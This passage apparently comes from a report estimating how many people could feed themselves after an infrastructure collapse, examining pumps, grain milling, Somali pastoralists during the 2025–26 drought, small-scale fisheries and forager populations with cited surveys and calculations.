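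With such a system, a village no longer needs diesel deliveries, the grid or hours of hand pumping. Supplying 300 people with drinking and cooking water takes 0.16 kilowatt-hours, less than a single 400-watt panel produces in an hour of strong sun, even if half is lost. Panels often last more than 20 years.

A solar pump's controller and motor usually fail much earlier than its panels, and a village can't make either. A blacksmith who can mend a hand pump's rod can't repair a burned-out circuit board. Lightning already destroys controllers, and if an electromagnetic pulse had caused the collapse, some might fail on the first day. Solar pumps would probably do better than hand pumps in the first year and worse in the tenth. A village would be safest if it kept its old hand pump when it installed a solar one, or at least kept a borehole it could open.

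The Joint Monitoring Programme's regional figures include solar-pumped systems under piped water and boreholes, so they don't show how many people drink from solar pumps. The 1.3 billion estimate above may leave out some of these people.

### Grinding and cooking the grain

Whole dry maize has to soak overnight and then boil for two or three hours, while maize meal makes porridge in about half an hour, so milling saves a good deal of firewood. Rice needs husking but not grinding. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and people make it safe by grating, soaking and drying the roots over several days. Hungry families sometimes cut this process short, and people who live on badly processed cassava for weeks can develop konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs.

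Many villages now take their grain to a diesel or electric mill. Nobody seems to have counted how many, which leaves a gap in any estimate of who could eat without power. A small diesel mill might grind 200 kg of grain and burn 2.5 liters of fuel an hour. For a hundred families of four, each needing 780 kg of grain a year, it would run for 390 hours and use almost 1,000 liters, or five drums. A village with that much diesel could mill for a year if none of the fuel went to tractors or pumps.

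After that, people would go back to the mortar or the grindstone. The family needs a little over 2 kg of grain a day. At 1 to 2 kg an hour, a plausible rate for pounding and sieving by hand, this takes about one to two hours a day, and the work uses some of the calories the grain provides. Mortars are still used in much of Africa. Where they have disappeared, a carpenter can hollow one out of a log.

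Fetching water and fuel takes more time without the grid. Almost 200 million rural people already need over half an hour for each round trip to an improved water source. In half of Malawi's households, women and girls spend more than 30 minutes a day carrying water, and in more than one in ten they spend over two hours. For a family there that already pounds its own maize and cooks on wood, daily chores would change little after a collapse. A family that now has a tap, bottled gas and a nearby mill would have to spend perhaps an hour a day fetching water, one or two hours gathering firewood and one or two pounding grain.

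That is three to five of the roughly 20 hours two adults can work in a day. In the planting season, they would also have to dig the field that a hired tractor used to plow.

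## Pastoralists and what they depend on

Pastoralists live mainly from livestock grazed on open rangeland, often moving with the herd. *United Nations declares 2026 international year of rangelands and pastoralists* (Briske, Niamir-Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAO has adopted a similar definition for the International Year. Farm censuses miss much of the open range, where herders use little fertilizer and few tractors. Pastoralists produce food with little or no fossil fuel, according to FAO's *rangelands and pastoralists are part of the answer* (2026). But many of them sell animals to buy grain, and much of that grain arrives by ship and truck.

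### Living from a herd

People can't digest grass, but cattle, sheep, goats and camels can, with the help of microbes in their stomachs. Herders can therefore get food from land that is too dry, cold or steep for crops. Rain is patchy in such places, so they move their animals to wherever grass has grown, sometimes travelling over 800 km in the driest areas.

Milk matters more than meat because an animal can give milk for years, while getting its meat means killing it. In northern Somalia, a camel gives 2 to 3 liters a day for a year after calving, and a goat gives a quarter to half a liter a day for about 90 days, according to *Somalia Livelihood Profiles* (2016), a survey by the famine-monitoring services FSNAU and FEWS NET. At about 700 kcal per liter, the camel provides some 640,000 kcal, enough to feed one person for ten months. The goat provides 24,000 kcal in a season, compared with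 perhaps 15,000 if the family eats it. Some East African herders also draw blood from the necks of living cattle and drink it, often mixed with milk. This helps when milk is short, but an animal needs weeks to recover.

Researchers often measure herds in livestock units, each roughly equal to one cow or ten sheep or goats. *Trade-offs for climate-resilient pastoral livelihoods in wildlife conservancies in the Mara ecosystem* gives 5 units per adult as the lowest published estimate of what a purely pastoral life requires. A third of the 258 Kenyan households in that study had less. Mongolian herders are better off on average. *Accounting for pastoralists in Mongolia*, from the League for Pastoral Peoples, reports 58 million animals and just over 250,000 herding households, or about 230 animals per household. Ethnographers put the poverty line in Iran and Mongolia at about 60 animals per household,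 according to *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households*.

The Hawd, a dry plateau on Somalia's border with Ethiopia, is a harder case. The table applies the milk yields above to typical herds there. The assumptions are that a third of the camels and 40% of the goats give milk in a given year, that families drink all the milk, and that each person needs 2,100 kcal a day.

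| Households | Share of households | People | Camels | Sheep and goats | Energy need covered by milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 7 | 9 | 65 | 44% |
| Middle | 50% | 8 | 22 | 96 | 89% |
| Better-off | 20% | 10 | 55 | 177 | 169% |

Meat might add 5 to 10 percentage points, so middle households would roughly meet their needs in an ordinary year, while poor ones would have about half of what they need. If everyone shared, the milk would cover 97% of the population's need. These results are plausible, since a survey in 2000 found that poor households got about 30% of their calories from milk and middle ones about 50%, and herders in this part of Somalia sell a good deal of their milk.

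### How many pastoralists there are

Estimates of the number of pastoralists worldwide range from 22 million to 500 million, according to *A case of benign neglect* (Johnsen, Niamir-Fuller and colleagues, 2019). The low figure counts people who live almost entirely from livestock. TheWaterChannel's *The World of Pastoralists (Lest We Forget)* gives at least 17.3 million in Africa, 3.4 million in West and South Asia and 2 million in Central Asia, and says the numbers rise sharply when agropastoralists, who also grow crops, are included. The high figure is still used in the International Year, for example in ICCA Consortium's *Pastoralism as pathway towards sustainability* (2026), which calls it only an estimate. IFAD's *The importance of data management for pastoral communities* gives a range of 200 to 500 million, and about 300 million for pastoralism and agropastoralism together in sub-Saharan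 Africa alone.

In Somalia, the number of pastoralists depends heavily on whether agropastoralists are counted. About 3.0 million rural people lived in the country's pastoral zones in 2014, or 5.1 million with the agropastoral zones included. Some definitions of pastoralists also include commercial ranchers, who may depend heavily on fuel and machines.

Most countries' official statistics do not separate pastoralists from crop farmers, so they can't be used to count pastoralists. According to the League for Pastoral Peoples' *Accounting for pastoralists*, Uganda has about 5 million pastoralists, who keep 44% of its cattle, but it has no official definition of "pastoralist" and no category for them in its surveys. In the 1980s and 1990s, census takers in several African countries left out mobile herders altogether, though this is now much less common.

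The number of animals provides a rough check. Pastoralists herd about 1 billion animals worldwide, according to FAO's *Everything you ever wanted to know about rangelands and pastoralists* (2026), so 500 million pastoralists would have only two each. If a third of the animals are cattle or camels and the rest are sheep and goats, the world's herd comes to

(0.33 × 1 billion) + (0.67 × 1 billion ÷ 10) ≈ 400 million livestock units

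At 5 units per adult, that would support 80 million adults, or about 100 million people including children. If half the animals were large, it would support about 140 million. The animal count is hardly more reliable than the count of people, and ownership is very unequal. Still, most of the 500 million must live partly from crops, wages or trade. Many of them also have small farms, so adding all 500 million to the 2 billion smallholders would count some people twice.

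### Grain bought with goats

The Turkana of northwest Kenya traditionally got 70% to 80% of their calories from milk and other animal products, according to *Socioeconomic status effects on health vary between rural and urban Turkana*. Few herders seem to live like that now. *High content of long-chain n-3 polyunsaturated fatty acids in red blood cells* measured the diet of Kenyan Maasai and found that milk provided 41% of the energy and maize meal 33%. *Nutritional Status of Maasai Pastoralists under Change* found that Maasai who have fewer animals and live closer to towns rely more on bought food.

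In the Hawd, bought cereals covered 55% to 65% of people's calorie needs in 2009–10, sugar another 18% to 24%, and oil 8% or 9%. So herders there bought over 80% of the calories they needed, about twice the share recorded for rural Ethiopians in a survey a year later. Milk was unusually scarce in 2009–10, a drought year. But even in a good year, only families with many camels can live almost entirely on milk, and only for some weeks during and after the rains.

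Herders buy grain because the exchange multiplies their calories. The amount they get depends on two prices:

grain per goat = price of a goat ÷ price of a kilogram of grain

Suppose selling a goat normally pays for 70 kg of grain. That grain provides about 245,000 kcal, 16 times what the family would get by eating the goat. The poor Hawd household of seven needs to buy about 840 kg of grain a year to cover 55% of its calories. At 70 kg per animal, it would have to sell 12 of its 65 sheep and goats, fewer than births might replace in a good year. If nobody had grain to sell, eating those 12 animals would feed the household for only 12 days.

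FSNAU and FEWS NET consider 5 to 10 camels and about 60 sheep and goats the minimum for a viable pastoral livelihood in the Hawd. In the table above, a herd of that size produces less than half the food its owners need, so it is viable only because they can trade.

### The drought of 2025 and 2026

The rains of October to December 2025 failed across most of Somalia. In some areas, it was the fourth poor season in a row. By February 2026, red sorghum in the southern town of Baidoa cost 59% more than its five-year average, and in January goats in most markets sold for 2% to 13% less than theirs, according to FEWS NET's *High needs expected through September despite anticipated average gu rains* (2026). With goats 8% cheaper, one goat would buy

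70 kg × 0.92 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 41 kg

or about 142,000 kcal, a loss of 42%. The loss varied from place to place, and this calculation combines prices from different markets. FEWS NET (2025) had put the amount of sorghum a goat could buy at only 12% below average in December. For the northern district of Qardho, its price assumptions for 2026 imply that a goat buys 15% to 37% less grain than in 2018–19.

The same drought hurt herders by raising grain prices and lowering livestock prices. Crops failed, so grain became scarce, and hungry families brought thin animals to market at the same time.

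Many animals also died. The Hawd and a neighboring zone lost up to 70% of their camels and 39% of their sheep and goats compared with the baseline herds. A cattle-herding area along the Juba River had the worst losses, with 63% of cattle and 71% of sheep and goats gone. In August, residents of a district in Ethiopia's Afar region were still reporting dry water sources and dead camels, goats and sheep, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

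If the poor Hawd household lost 39% of its sheep and goats, it would have 40 left. At 41 kg of grain per goat, it would have to sell 21 of them to buy its grain for the year. The herd could not replace half its animals in a year, so the household would have few left to sell the next year. Families also sell camels, milk and charcoal, and receive gifts from relatives, but all of these were scarcer too. With 70% of the camels gone, milk would cover only about a third of the Hawd's energy need, even if everyone shared it. That estimate assumes the surviving animals gave normal yields, but many had stopped giving milk.

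Sorghum prices in Baidoa reached a record in May, 119% above average, while Hajj demand helped push goat prices up to 95% above average in some markets, according to FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026). Herders who still had healthy animals near those markets were therefore partly protected from high sorghum prices. Even so, drought drove over 536,000 Somalis from their homes between January and late June.

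Somalia imports 60% to 70% of its food, and the price of imported rice was only 16% above average in February. In an infrastructure collapse, herders would face a similar drought without imported rice, food aid or Saudi buyers for their livestock. The famine of 2010–11 killed an estimated 260,000 people in Somalia even though ships were running.

### Boreholes, drugs, phones and export buyers

Cattle drink about 30 liters a day in hot weather, so 100 of them need as much water as a village of 300 people uses for drinking and cooking. Many livestock boreholes are deep. Lifting the herd's daily 3,000 liters from 150 meters takes 4.4 million joules, or 16 hours of steady work by one person using a pump that loses no energy. A few families could manage that for a while, but not for several herds at once. When the diesel for the pumps ran out, herders would have to move to rivers and shallow wells,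 and their cattle couldn't graze around the borehole in the dry season.

Hand-dug wells don't work in most of the Hawd, so people there rely mainly on berkads, tanks that collect rainwater. When these run dry, trucks bring water. In January 2026, rural water prices in the worst-hit parts of Somalia were 170% to 313% higher than usual. Wealthier herders also buy fodder in a drought and sometimes move their animals by truck. In a collapse, families would have to leave earlier, on foot, with animals that might be too weak to walk.

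Losing veterinary drugs would probably do damage more slowly. Most Maasai diagnose and treat their own animals, according to *Medical pluralism and livestock health*, and herders know many medicinal plants. But they also use factory-made drugs, and plants are unlikely to replace all of them. Vaccines would spoil without refrigeration. In northern Somalia, sheep and goat pox, lung disease in goats, and tick-borne diseases are already common, and outbreaks often go untreated because veterinary services are weak. Herds would still benefit from past vaccination, which helped eradicate rinderpest, the virus that killed most of East Africa's cattle in the 1890s.

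Herders now use mobile phones to ask about rain, pasture and prices, and to receive money from relatives abroad. Without phones, they would have to send scouts again, and would sometimes move a herd to pasture that others had already grazed.

The Gulf states have banned Somali livestock several times, including in 2000, 2002 and 2006, because of problems with health certificates. Many herders turned to selling charcoal, which helped destroy half the forest on the Sool plateau in northern Somalia in about 15 years. They could still buy imported food with the money. In a collapse, they would lose their export buyers and their imported food at the same time.

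### Herding without these supports

Pastoralists have ways of surviving bad years that need no industry. They move, and they keep several kinds of animals because each copes differently. Camels give milk through the dry season, while sheep and goats breed quickly. After the 2000 to 2004 drought in northern Somalia, sheep and goat flocks had returned to their earlier size by 2008, but camel herds were still much smaller. Wealthier families also give milk and animals to poorer ones.

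Large herds also help. *Why Herd Size Matters* (Næss and Bårdsen, 2013) found that when Saami reindeer herds in Norway crashed, owners of larger herds lost more animals but still had more afterward. In a collapse, however, everyone would want a larger herd, and herders would have fewer buyers for surplus animals. *Climate variability, pastoral and agro-pastoral livestock systems, and human nutrition*, a review of research in African drylands, reports that larger herds feed families better only until they exceed what the range can support. After that, pasture deteriorates and milk yields fall.

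Herders lived without most of these supports within living memory, which is the best evidence of their resilience. Before the 1950s, the Sool plateau had few permanent water points. Herders took camels to distant pasture for 30 days at a time before returning to water, and they left the plateau in the dry season, which let the grass recover.

But there were far fewer people then. Somalia had roughly 2 to 3 million inhabitants in 1950, and its pastoral zones alone had 3 million in 2014. The land has also deteriorated. Bare ground on the plateau and nearby spread almost fivefold in about 15 years. The old way of herding would probably still work for some of today's herders, especially those with many camels, but not for all.

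The others would need grain from farmers, as many herders did before trucks. A pack camel can carry about 150 kg, so the poor Hawd household could bring home its yearly 840 kg of grain in six loads. But the farmers would need grain to spare, and in the dry country where most herders live, the drought that kills the animals also ruins the harvest.

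## Small-scale fishing as a source of food

Fishers, like herders, get food from places where nobody grows crops. Wild fish need no feed, fertilizer or pesticide. Small-scale fishing has no agreed definition, but it usually means labor-intensive fishing with simple gear, close to home. It ranges from gathering clams at low tide to fishing from 12-meter motorboats. Nearly half a billion people depend on it at least partly, but fish contain few calories, so very few people could live on fish alone.

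### Counting fish and fishers

*Illuminating Hidden Harvests* (2023), by FAO, Duke University and WorldFish, is the most thorough count of small-scale fishing and had more than 800 contributors. Experts compiled catch records for 58 countries and territories, which account for 69% of the world's marine catch and 63% of its inland catch. They used the most common definition of small-scale fishing in each country. Its counts of people come from household surveys in 78 countries. *Illuminating the multidimensional contributions of small-scale fisheries* (Basurto, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest version of the results.

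| Worldwide estimate | Central figure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale catch per year | 37.3 million tonnes | 27–53 million |
| People working in small-scale fishing for pay or profit | 60 million | 52–68 million |
| People fishing mainly for their own household | 53 million | 43–62 million |
| People at least partly dependent, including household members | 492 million | 447–535 million |

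Small-scale fisheries land at least 40% of the world's catch. For countries without case studies, this estimate relies on a regression fitted to the countries that had them. The regression predicts marine catch from a country's region, economic output and number of small-scale fishing jobs, and inland catch from its region and its landings in FAO's database. The inland total is 99.7% of FAO's own figure, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since FAO's data went into the prediction.

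The true catch is probably higher, because official statistics often miss small boats. The United Kingdom generally reports only catches from vessels at least 10 meters long, which make up 21% of its fleet, according to Mongabay's *Small-scale fishers’ role in feeding the planet goes overlooked* (2025). Records are worst for people who fish on foot in remote ponds and wetlands. These people would also lose the least if infrastructure collapsed.

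*Fishing for subsistence constitutes a livelihood safety net* (Virdin, Basurto and colleagues, 2023) estimates the number of people engaged in subsistence fishing from surveys in 78 countries. These countries have 79% of the world's population but are not a random sample, so the researchers gave more weight to those that resembled the countries without surveys. They then predicted the missing numbers from farm employment, income, length of coastline and area of inland water.

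The figure of 53 million subsistence fishers is less reliable than the others. Only 32 of the 78 surveys had data on subsistence fishing, and most of those counted anyone who had done it even once in the past year. In seven countries with better data, subsistence fishers spent an average of 4.2 hours a week fishing. Many also farm, including 90% of those in Myanmar, so adding subsistence fishers to the world's smallholders would count many people twice.

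Of the 60 million commercial workers, about 27 million catch fish, 24 million trade it and 7.5 million process it. A woman who sells smoked fish in a city market depends on small-scale fishing for her living, but she would have nothing to sell if the boats or trucks stopped.

### Good nutrition, few calories

A kilogram of lean fish flesh has about 1,000 kcal, and about 60% of a whole fish is edible. For somebody who needs 2,100 kcal a day, living on fish alone would take

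2,100 kcal ÷ (1,000 kcal per kg × 0.6) = 3.5 kg of whole fish a day

The first row of the table gives that amount, and the others give what small fisheries now supply.

| | Whole fish per person per day | Energy | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living on fish alone | 3,500 g | 2,100 kcal | 100% |
| World small-scale catch, divided among the 492 million people partly dependent on it | 208 g | 125 kcal | 6% |
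| Small-scale catch per inhabitant, Oceania | 144 g | 86 kcal | 4% |
| Subsistence catch per member of fishing households, 14 countries | 74 g | 45 kcal | 2% |

Sardines and other oily fish can have twice as many calories as lean fish, and people eat small ones nearly whole. Somebody who caught only small oily fish could manage on a little over 1 kg a day, still several times the amounts in the table. The 2.1 kg of lean flesh that a person would need daily would also contain about 400 g of protein, more than the liver can process for long. Peoples who have lived mostly from the water, such as the Inuit, got much of their energy from the fat of seals and whales.

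If people ate the entire small-scale catch, its energy would be enough for

37.3 billion kg × 0.6 × 1,000 kcal ÷ (2,100 kcal × 365) ≈ 29 million people

The same fish contains enough protein to give about 230 million people 50 g a day, roughly what an adult needs. Fish is therefore most useful to people who already have a staple food. A household with a self-sufficiency ratio of 0.75 would still be hungry if it fished at today's average rate, but it would be less likely to have other kinds of malnutrition.

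Basurto and colleagues estimate that small-scale fisheries provide an average of 20% of the intake of six nutrients for as many as 2.3 billion people who live within 20 km of a coast or large lake. The nutrients are calcium, iron, zinc, selenium, vitamin A and omega-3 fatty acids. The share is 50% for omega-3s but only 3% for vitamin A. These figures come from dividing each country's catch evenly among everyone near the water, not from records of who ate it.

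Virdin and colleagues estimate that subsistence fishers and their families in 14 countries get 26% of the recommended intake of the same nutrients from their catch. That figure appears to assume 100 g of fish a day, but the average in those countries was 74 g, which would supply about 19%.

Fishing for longer would help, but probably not enough. Suppose one member of a 4.4-person household fishes for 4.2 hours a week. To supply each person with 74 g of fish a day, that fisher has to catch about 0.55 kg an hour, or roughly 330 kcal. The family of four from the earlier examples needs 7,500 kcal a day, which would take nearly 23 hours of fishing a day at that rate. This estimate is crude. The hours and the catches come from mostly different countries, and a skilled fisher on a well-stocked lake would catch much more.

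### Engines, nets, hooks, ice and salt

About two-thirds of the world's 4.9 million fishing vessels had engines in 2022, by FAO's estimate, and most of these are small boats. A 15-horsepower outboard burns roughly 5 liters of gasoline an hour. A crew that runs it for three hours and lands 40 kg of fish burns about 120,000 kcal of fuel and brings back about 24,000 kcal of food. Without gasoline, the crew would have to paddle or sail. At 5 km an hour, a round trip to fishing grounds 10 km offshore would take four hours, and the crew would have to stay ashore in weather that a motorboat could handle.

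Fishers without engines already catch much less. FAO, Duke University and WorldFish found that the catch per fisher was much higher on motorized boats, both at sea and inland. Fishing at the smallest scale, where people typically have no boat or machinery, provides under 1% of the marine small-scale catch and 12.9% of the inland catch, where the researchers had details of how people fished. Applied to the world totals, those shares give

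(0.01 × 25.1) + (0.129 × 12.2) ≈ 1.8 million tonnes

at most, or enough energy for 1.4 million people. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, since it excludes many canoes and sailing boats, and crews that lost their engines would not stop fishing. If they kept between a quarter and a half of today's small-scale catch, which is only a guess, they would have 9 to 19 million tonnes, with enough energy for 7 to 15 million people.

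Nets would last longer than fuel. Most are nylon, which doesn't rot, and villagers could mend them with twine from nets beyond repair. Idle trawlers would provide more netting, though much of it is too coarse for small fish. Eventually people would have to go back to cotton or hemp nets, which take weeks to make by hand and rot quickly unless they are dried after use and treated with tar or tannin. Hooks rust and get lost, but a blacksmith can make them from wire or nails. People can also weave traps from bamboo or branches without any factory-made materials.

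Ice would run out almost at once, since ice plants need electricity. In tropical heat, fish can spoil within a day. Armitage, Aheto and colleagues, in *Small-scale fishing, including subsistence fishing*, describe storage methods in small fisheries that range from no cold storage to an ice hold below deck. Even with today's refrigeration, people eat only 54% of the world's fish harvest, according to *Technology-driven reduction of fish post-harvest loss could enhance food security*. The rest includes fishmeal and discarded parts as well as spoiled fish.

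Without ice, fishers would have to preserve their catch, or sell or share it within a few hours' walk of the landing site. Small fish dry in the sun in a few days in dry weather. Larger fish need to be smoked or salted, and salting takes about 1 kg of salt for every 3 or 4 kg of fish. Thirty liters of seawater contain 1 kg of salt, and on a dry coast the sun can evaporate the water. On a rainy coast, boiling it away would take about 30 kg of firewood, so most people would smoke their fish instead.

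### Lakes, rice fields and islands

Fishing would help most where people can reach the water on foot and also grow a staple. About 68% of subsistence fishers fish in inland waters, and Laos is the extreme case. In 2017, 17% of people there had fished or processed fish for their own households in the week before they were surveyed, as had 25% in Savannakhet province.

In much of Southeast Asia, fish swim into flooded rice fields, and families catch them with baskets and small traps, along with frogs, crabs and snails. A hectare might yield 100 kg of wild fish in a season. From half a hectare, the family of four would get 30 kg of flesh, enough to meet its energy needs for four days. But the fish would add protein and fat to a diet of rice, and catching them takes no fuel. The fields might hold more fish after a collapse, because farmers would run out of pesticides, many of which kill fish.

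Lakes and rivers matter at least as much in parts of Africa. Basurto and colleagues estimate that inland catches could supply 32% of the intake of the six nutrients for 146 million people there. Virdin and colleagues cite a study of Malawi, Uganda and Tanzania in which households near small fisheries were 13% more likely to have adequate food than those farthest away. Some of that advantage probably comes from selling fish, so it would shrink once traders could no longer carry the catch inland.

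Oceania has the largest small-scale catch per person, 52.6 kg a year. This seems to be an average of national figures, since the region's total catch is only about 12 kg per inhabitant when Australia is included. Pacific islanders who have gardens are well placed to feed themselves. Most villagers in Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu grow sweet potatoes, taro or other root crops, and fish supplies the protein that these crops lack.

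On many coral atolls, people fish every day but eat imported rice and flour. The soil is thin and salty, and the main local source of calories is often the coconut, at roughly 1,400 kcal each. A person living on coconuts alone would need about 550 a year, which perhaps 11 palms could produce. South Tarawa, the capital of Kiribati, has about 63,000 people on about 16 square kilometers. Even if 100 palms grew on every hectare, leaving no space for houses or roads, each person would have only 2.5 palms. On outer islands with few inhabitants, people could probably live on coconuts, breadfruit, swamp taro and fish.

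The Maldives would be worse off, despite having one of the largest catches per person in the world. Its fishers land roughly 140,000 tonnes a year, mostly tuna, for about 520,000 people. If they exported none, each person would have 0.74 kg of whole fish a day, or about 440 kcal, which is a fifth of what a person needs. The catch also depends on motorboats. The country grows very little grain, so most Maldivians would starve unless they could leave.

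### Fewer ships and more fishers

An infrastructure collapse would also stop the industrial fleets, which catch about 55 million tonnes a year. These fleets compete with small-scale fishers in many places, and Armitage and colleagues count that competition among the major threats to the fishers' livelihoods. Stocks can recover when large boats stop fishing. Each world war halted most fishing in the North Sea, and trawlers had much better catches for a few years afterwards. Sardines and anchovies near the shore would be the most useful gain, particularly in West Africa, where factories now turn some of them into fishmeal. Canoes would have more trouble reaching the tuna that industrial ships catch in the open Pacific.

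Hungry people would put more pressure on the fish near shore. If one in 20 of the 2.3 billion people living near water began to fish, they would add 115 million fishers, more than twice the present number of subsistence fishers. A standard model of a fish stock gives some idea of the result:

yearly catch = 4 × largest sustainable catch × f × (1 − f)

Here f is the amount of fishing, as a fraction of the amount that would wipe out the stock. Suppose a village reef can sustain a catch of 10 tonnes a year, and the village takes that much with f at 0.5. Then relatives arrive from the city, and the amount of fishing rises by half, to 0.75. At first the catch rises to an annual rate of 15 tonnes, because the reef still has plenty of fish. As the stock shrinks, the catch falls to 7.5 tonnes a year, and each fisher brings home half as much as before the relatives came. If the amount of fishing had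 instead doubled, from 0.5 to 1, the stock would eventually disappear.

Villagers could prevent overfishing by limiting who fishes and when, as many Pacific communities traditionally do, but they would have to turn away hungry relatives while the catch was still rising. Small lake fish that breed within a year could withstand much heavier fishing than groupers and giant clams, which take years to mature.

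## Foragers and uncontacted peoples

Foragers live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing for wild food. They use no fertilizer or irrigation, so an infrastructure collapse would harm them less than it would most farmers and herders. It would least affect uncontacted peoples, the Indigenous groups that avoid sustained contact with outsiders. But there are too few foragers to noticeably change the total number of people who could feed themselves, and wild food could not support many more people.

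### How many foragers there are

*Hunting and Gathering Societies* (Vejar, 2021) cites a 2003 estimate by Stiles of about 1.3 million hunter-gatherers worldwide. Only 170,000 to 218,000 of them practiced hunting and gathering, and fewer than 11,000 lived without outside influence. In a world of 8 billion people, 1.3 million is about one person in 6,000, and 218,000 is about one in 37,000.

The first two figures are so far apart because many members of traditionally foraging peoples no longer live by foraging. CIFOR's *First estimate of Pygmy population in Central Africa reveals their plight* puts the number of Pygmies, the Indigenous peoples of the Central African forests, at up to 920,000, which would be most of the 1.3 million. But according to Lee and Daly's *Foragers and others* (1999), Pygmies have worked for and traded with farming villages for centuries, and spend only part of the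 year living more independently in the forest. A count of foragers could therefore include nearly all of them or hardly any, depending on the definition.

Almost all foragers in tropical South America plant gardens, and most of the Siberian peoples classed as hunter-gatherers have also herded reindeer. *Hunter-Gatherers and their Neighbors in Asia, Africa, and South America* (Ikeya and Hitchcock, 2016) describes other foragers who work on cattle ranches or trade game and honey for crops. Anthropologists disagree about whether people could live in tropical rainforest without starchy crops such as yams and cassava. If they can't, some forest foragers would need farming neighbors with food to spare, though those neighbors could probably grow cassava without industrial inputs.

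Kramer and Codding's *Hunters and Gatherers in the Twenty-First Century* cites a far higher estimate, that hunter-gatherers were 1% of the world's population in the 1960s. That would have been about 30 million people, which is almost certainly a mistake.

### Three peoples and their food

The Hadza of northern Tanzania are among the best-studied foragers. About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, but only about 300 get most of their calories from wild food, according to *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*. *Oral health in transition* reports that Hadza who live in the bush get 46% to 53% of their calories from wild plants, 32% to 35% from game and birds, 11% to 15% from honey and bee larvae, and at most 8% from farm products. No Hadza are thought to live on wild food alone all the time.

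These shares describe the most traditional camps. For *Gendered movement ecology and landscape use in Hadza hunter-gatherers*, researchers chose camps where people lived almost entirely by foraging and avoided those with tourism or paid work. They estimated that wild food supplied 90% to 100% of the calories there. Such figures are often rough. In *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation*, which compares twelve foraging and mixed societies, ethnographers who had no measurements for their site estimated the shares from experience.

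The Hadza have also shown that people can return to foraging. In the mid-1960s, the government moved them into permanent housing, where infectious diseases damaged their health. Most had gone back to hunting and gathering by 1979, according to *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations*. The adults who returned had grown up as foragers, however, and had more land. The Hadza have lost 75% to 90% of their land over the past 50 years, according to *Appendix 2 Glossary*.

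The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia hunt and fish but live mainly on the crops they grow. *The Influence of Markets on the Nutrition Transition of Hunter-Gatherers* reports that crops provide 61.9% of the energy in the food they don't buy, fish 15.6%, livestock 7.5% and wild game 6.1%. In a collapse, they would be better off than most smallholders because they could fish and hunt when a crop failed. They are buying more food than they used to, and in one survey 61% of households reported buying some.

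Arctic hunters depend far more on industry. Kramer and Codding place the Inuit among the foraging peoples who rely most on state programs, which also provide some of their paid jobs. A hunter who travels by snowmobile and shoots seals with a rifle needs gasoline, spare parts and ammunition, and usually a wage to pay for them. Without gasoline, hunters would need dog teams, which few families still keep. A team of ten dogs eats about as many calories in winter as ten people, so hunters would have to catch much more to feed their dogs. Many Arctic villages also heat houses with oil that arrives by ship.

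### How many people wild food can support

Before farming began, everyone was a forager. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* puts the world's population then at about 4 million, and Gowdy, in *Our hunter-gatherer future*, gives 4 to 6 million. Today's population is at least 1,300 times larger. The table compares population densities, using about 130 million square kilometers of ice-free land for the world and 4,000 square kilometers for the Hadza.

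| Population | People per square kilometer |
|---|---|
| Foragers in prehistoric northern Europe | 0.001–0.002 |
| World before farming | 0.03–0.05 |
| Hadza today | 0.25 |
| Foragers in ice-age Australia and New Guinea, modeled maximum | 0.55–0.57 |
| World today | About 60 |

The European figure comes from *Tracing long-term demographic changes*. The Hadza figure is too high as a count of people who live by foraging alone, because most of the Hadza it includes get much of their food in other ways.

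The highest forager density in the table comes from *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*. Using plant growth, the researchers estimated that Sahul, the landmass that Australia and New Guinea formed when sea levels were lower, could feed at most 6.3 to 6.5 million people. That is more than the usual estimates for the whole world before farming, and much more than earlier estimates for Sahul. The result is best treated as a ceiling, because the researchers had no direct evidence for the exact relationship they used between plant growth and population.

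Even that ceiling is far below the number of people who live there now. Australia and New Guinea cover about 8.5 million square kilometers today, so at the modeled density they could feed

0.56 × 8.5 million ≈ 4.8 million foragers

About 43 million people live in Sahul (Australia and New Guinea), one of the most sparsely populated inhabited regions on Earth. That is nine times as many as foraging could support there in the Sahul model. At the Hadza's population density, Tanzania could feed about 220,000 foragers, equal to 0.3% of its current population of roughly 70 million. If land everywhere supported as many foragers per square kilometre as in the Sahul model, the world could feed about 73 million people, less than 1% of those alive now.

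Hunting would not make up the difference for long. The world's wild land mammals weigh roughly 20 million tonnes in total. If half of that weight is edible and a kilogram of meat has 1,400 kcal, they contain

20 billion kg × 0.5 × 1,400 kcal ≈ 14 trillion kcal

Eating every wild mammal on land would feed humanity, which needs about 17 trillion kcal a day, for less than one day. Much of that meat is also far from cities. Hunters would first kill off the game near towns, roads and rivers, and large, slow-breeding animals such as tapirs and many monkeys would take years to recover.

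Wild plants and insects would help in some places, but people have to know which ones are safe to eat, and most city dwellers would have to learn this from scratch. *Food environment change on wild food consumption in rural Tanzania* (Olesen, Powell and colleagues, 2024) asked people in four forest villages in Tanzania's East Usambara Mountains whether they had gathered wild food in the past week. In 2009, 99% had done so in the wet season and 90% in the dry season. By 2021–22, the shares were down to 72% and 61%. Most people there still gather, but fewer children are probably learning how.

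Newcomers would also take food from the foragers already there. A Hadza camp has 20 to 30 people and moves every six to eight weeks, after eating much of the food nearby. If 10,000 people from farms and towns moved onto the Hadza's 4,000 square kilometers, the land would hold eleven times as many people, and food that used to last a camp seven weeks would last less than five days. According to an older text by Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, the Mataco, Ache and Irula already had too little land left to support themselves by hunting and gathering.

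### Counting uncontacted peoples

The most detailed count of uncontacted peoples is *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the advocacy group Survival International. It identifies at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries, counting Indonesian-ruled West Papua as a country. About 95% of them live in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil. Peru has 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13, though some groups live across borders and the world total counts them only once. Eight are in Asia and the Pacific.

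Researchers rarely see the uncontacted people they are counting. They look for footprints, abandoned shelters, gardens and hunting trails, and interview Indigenous neighbors, anthropologists and officials. Survival International required either direct accounts from at least two sources or government-verified evidence to add a group to the list.

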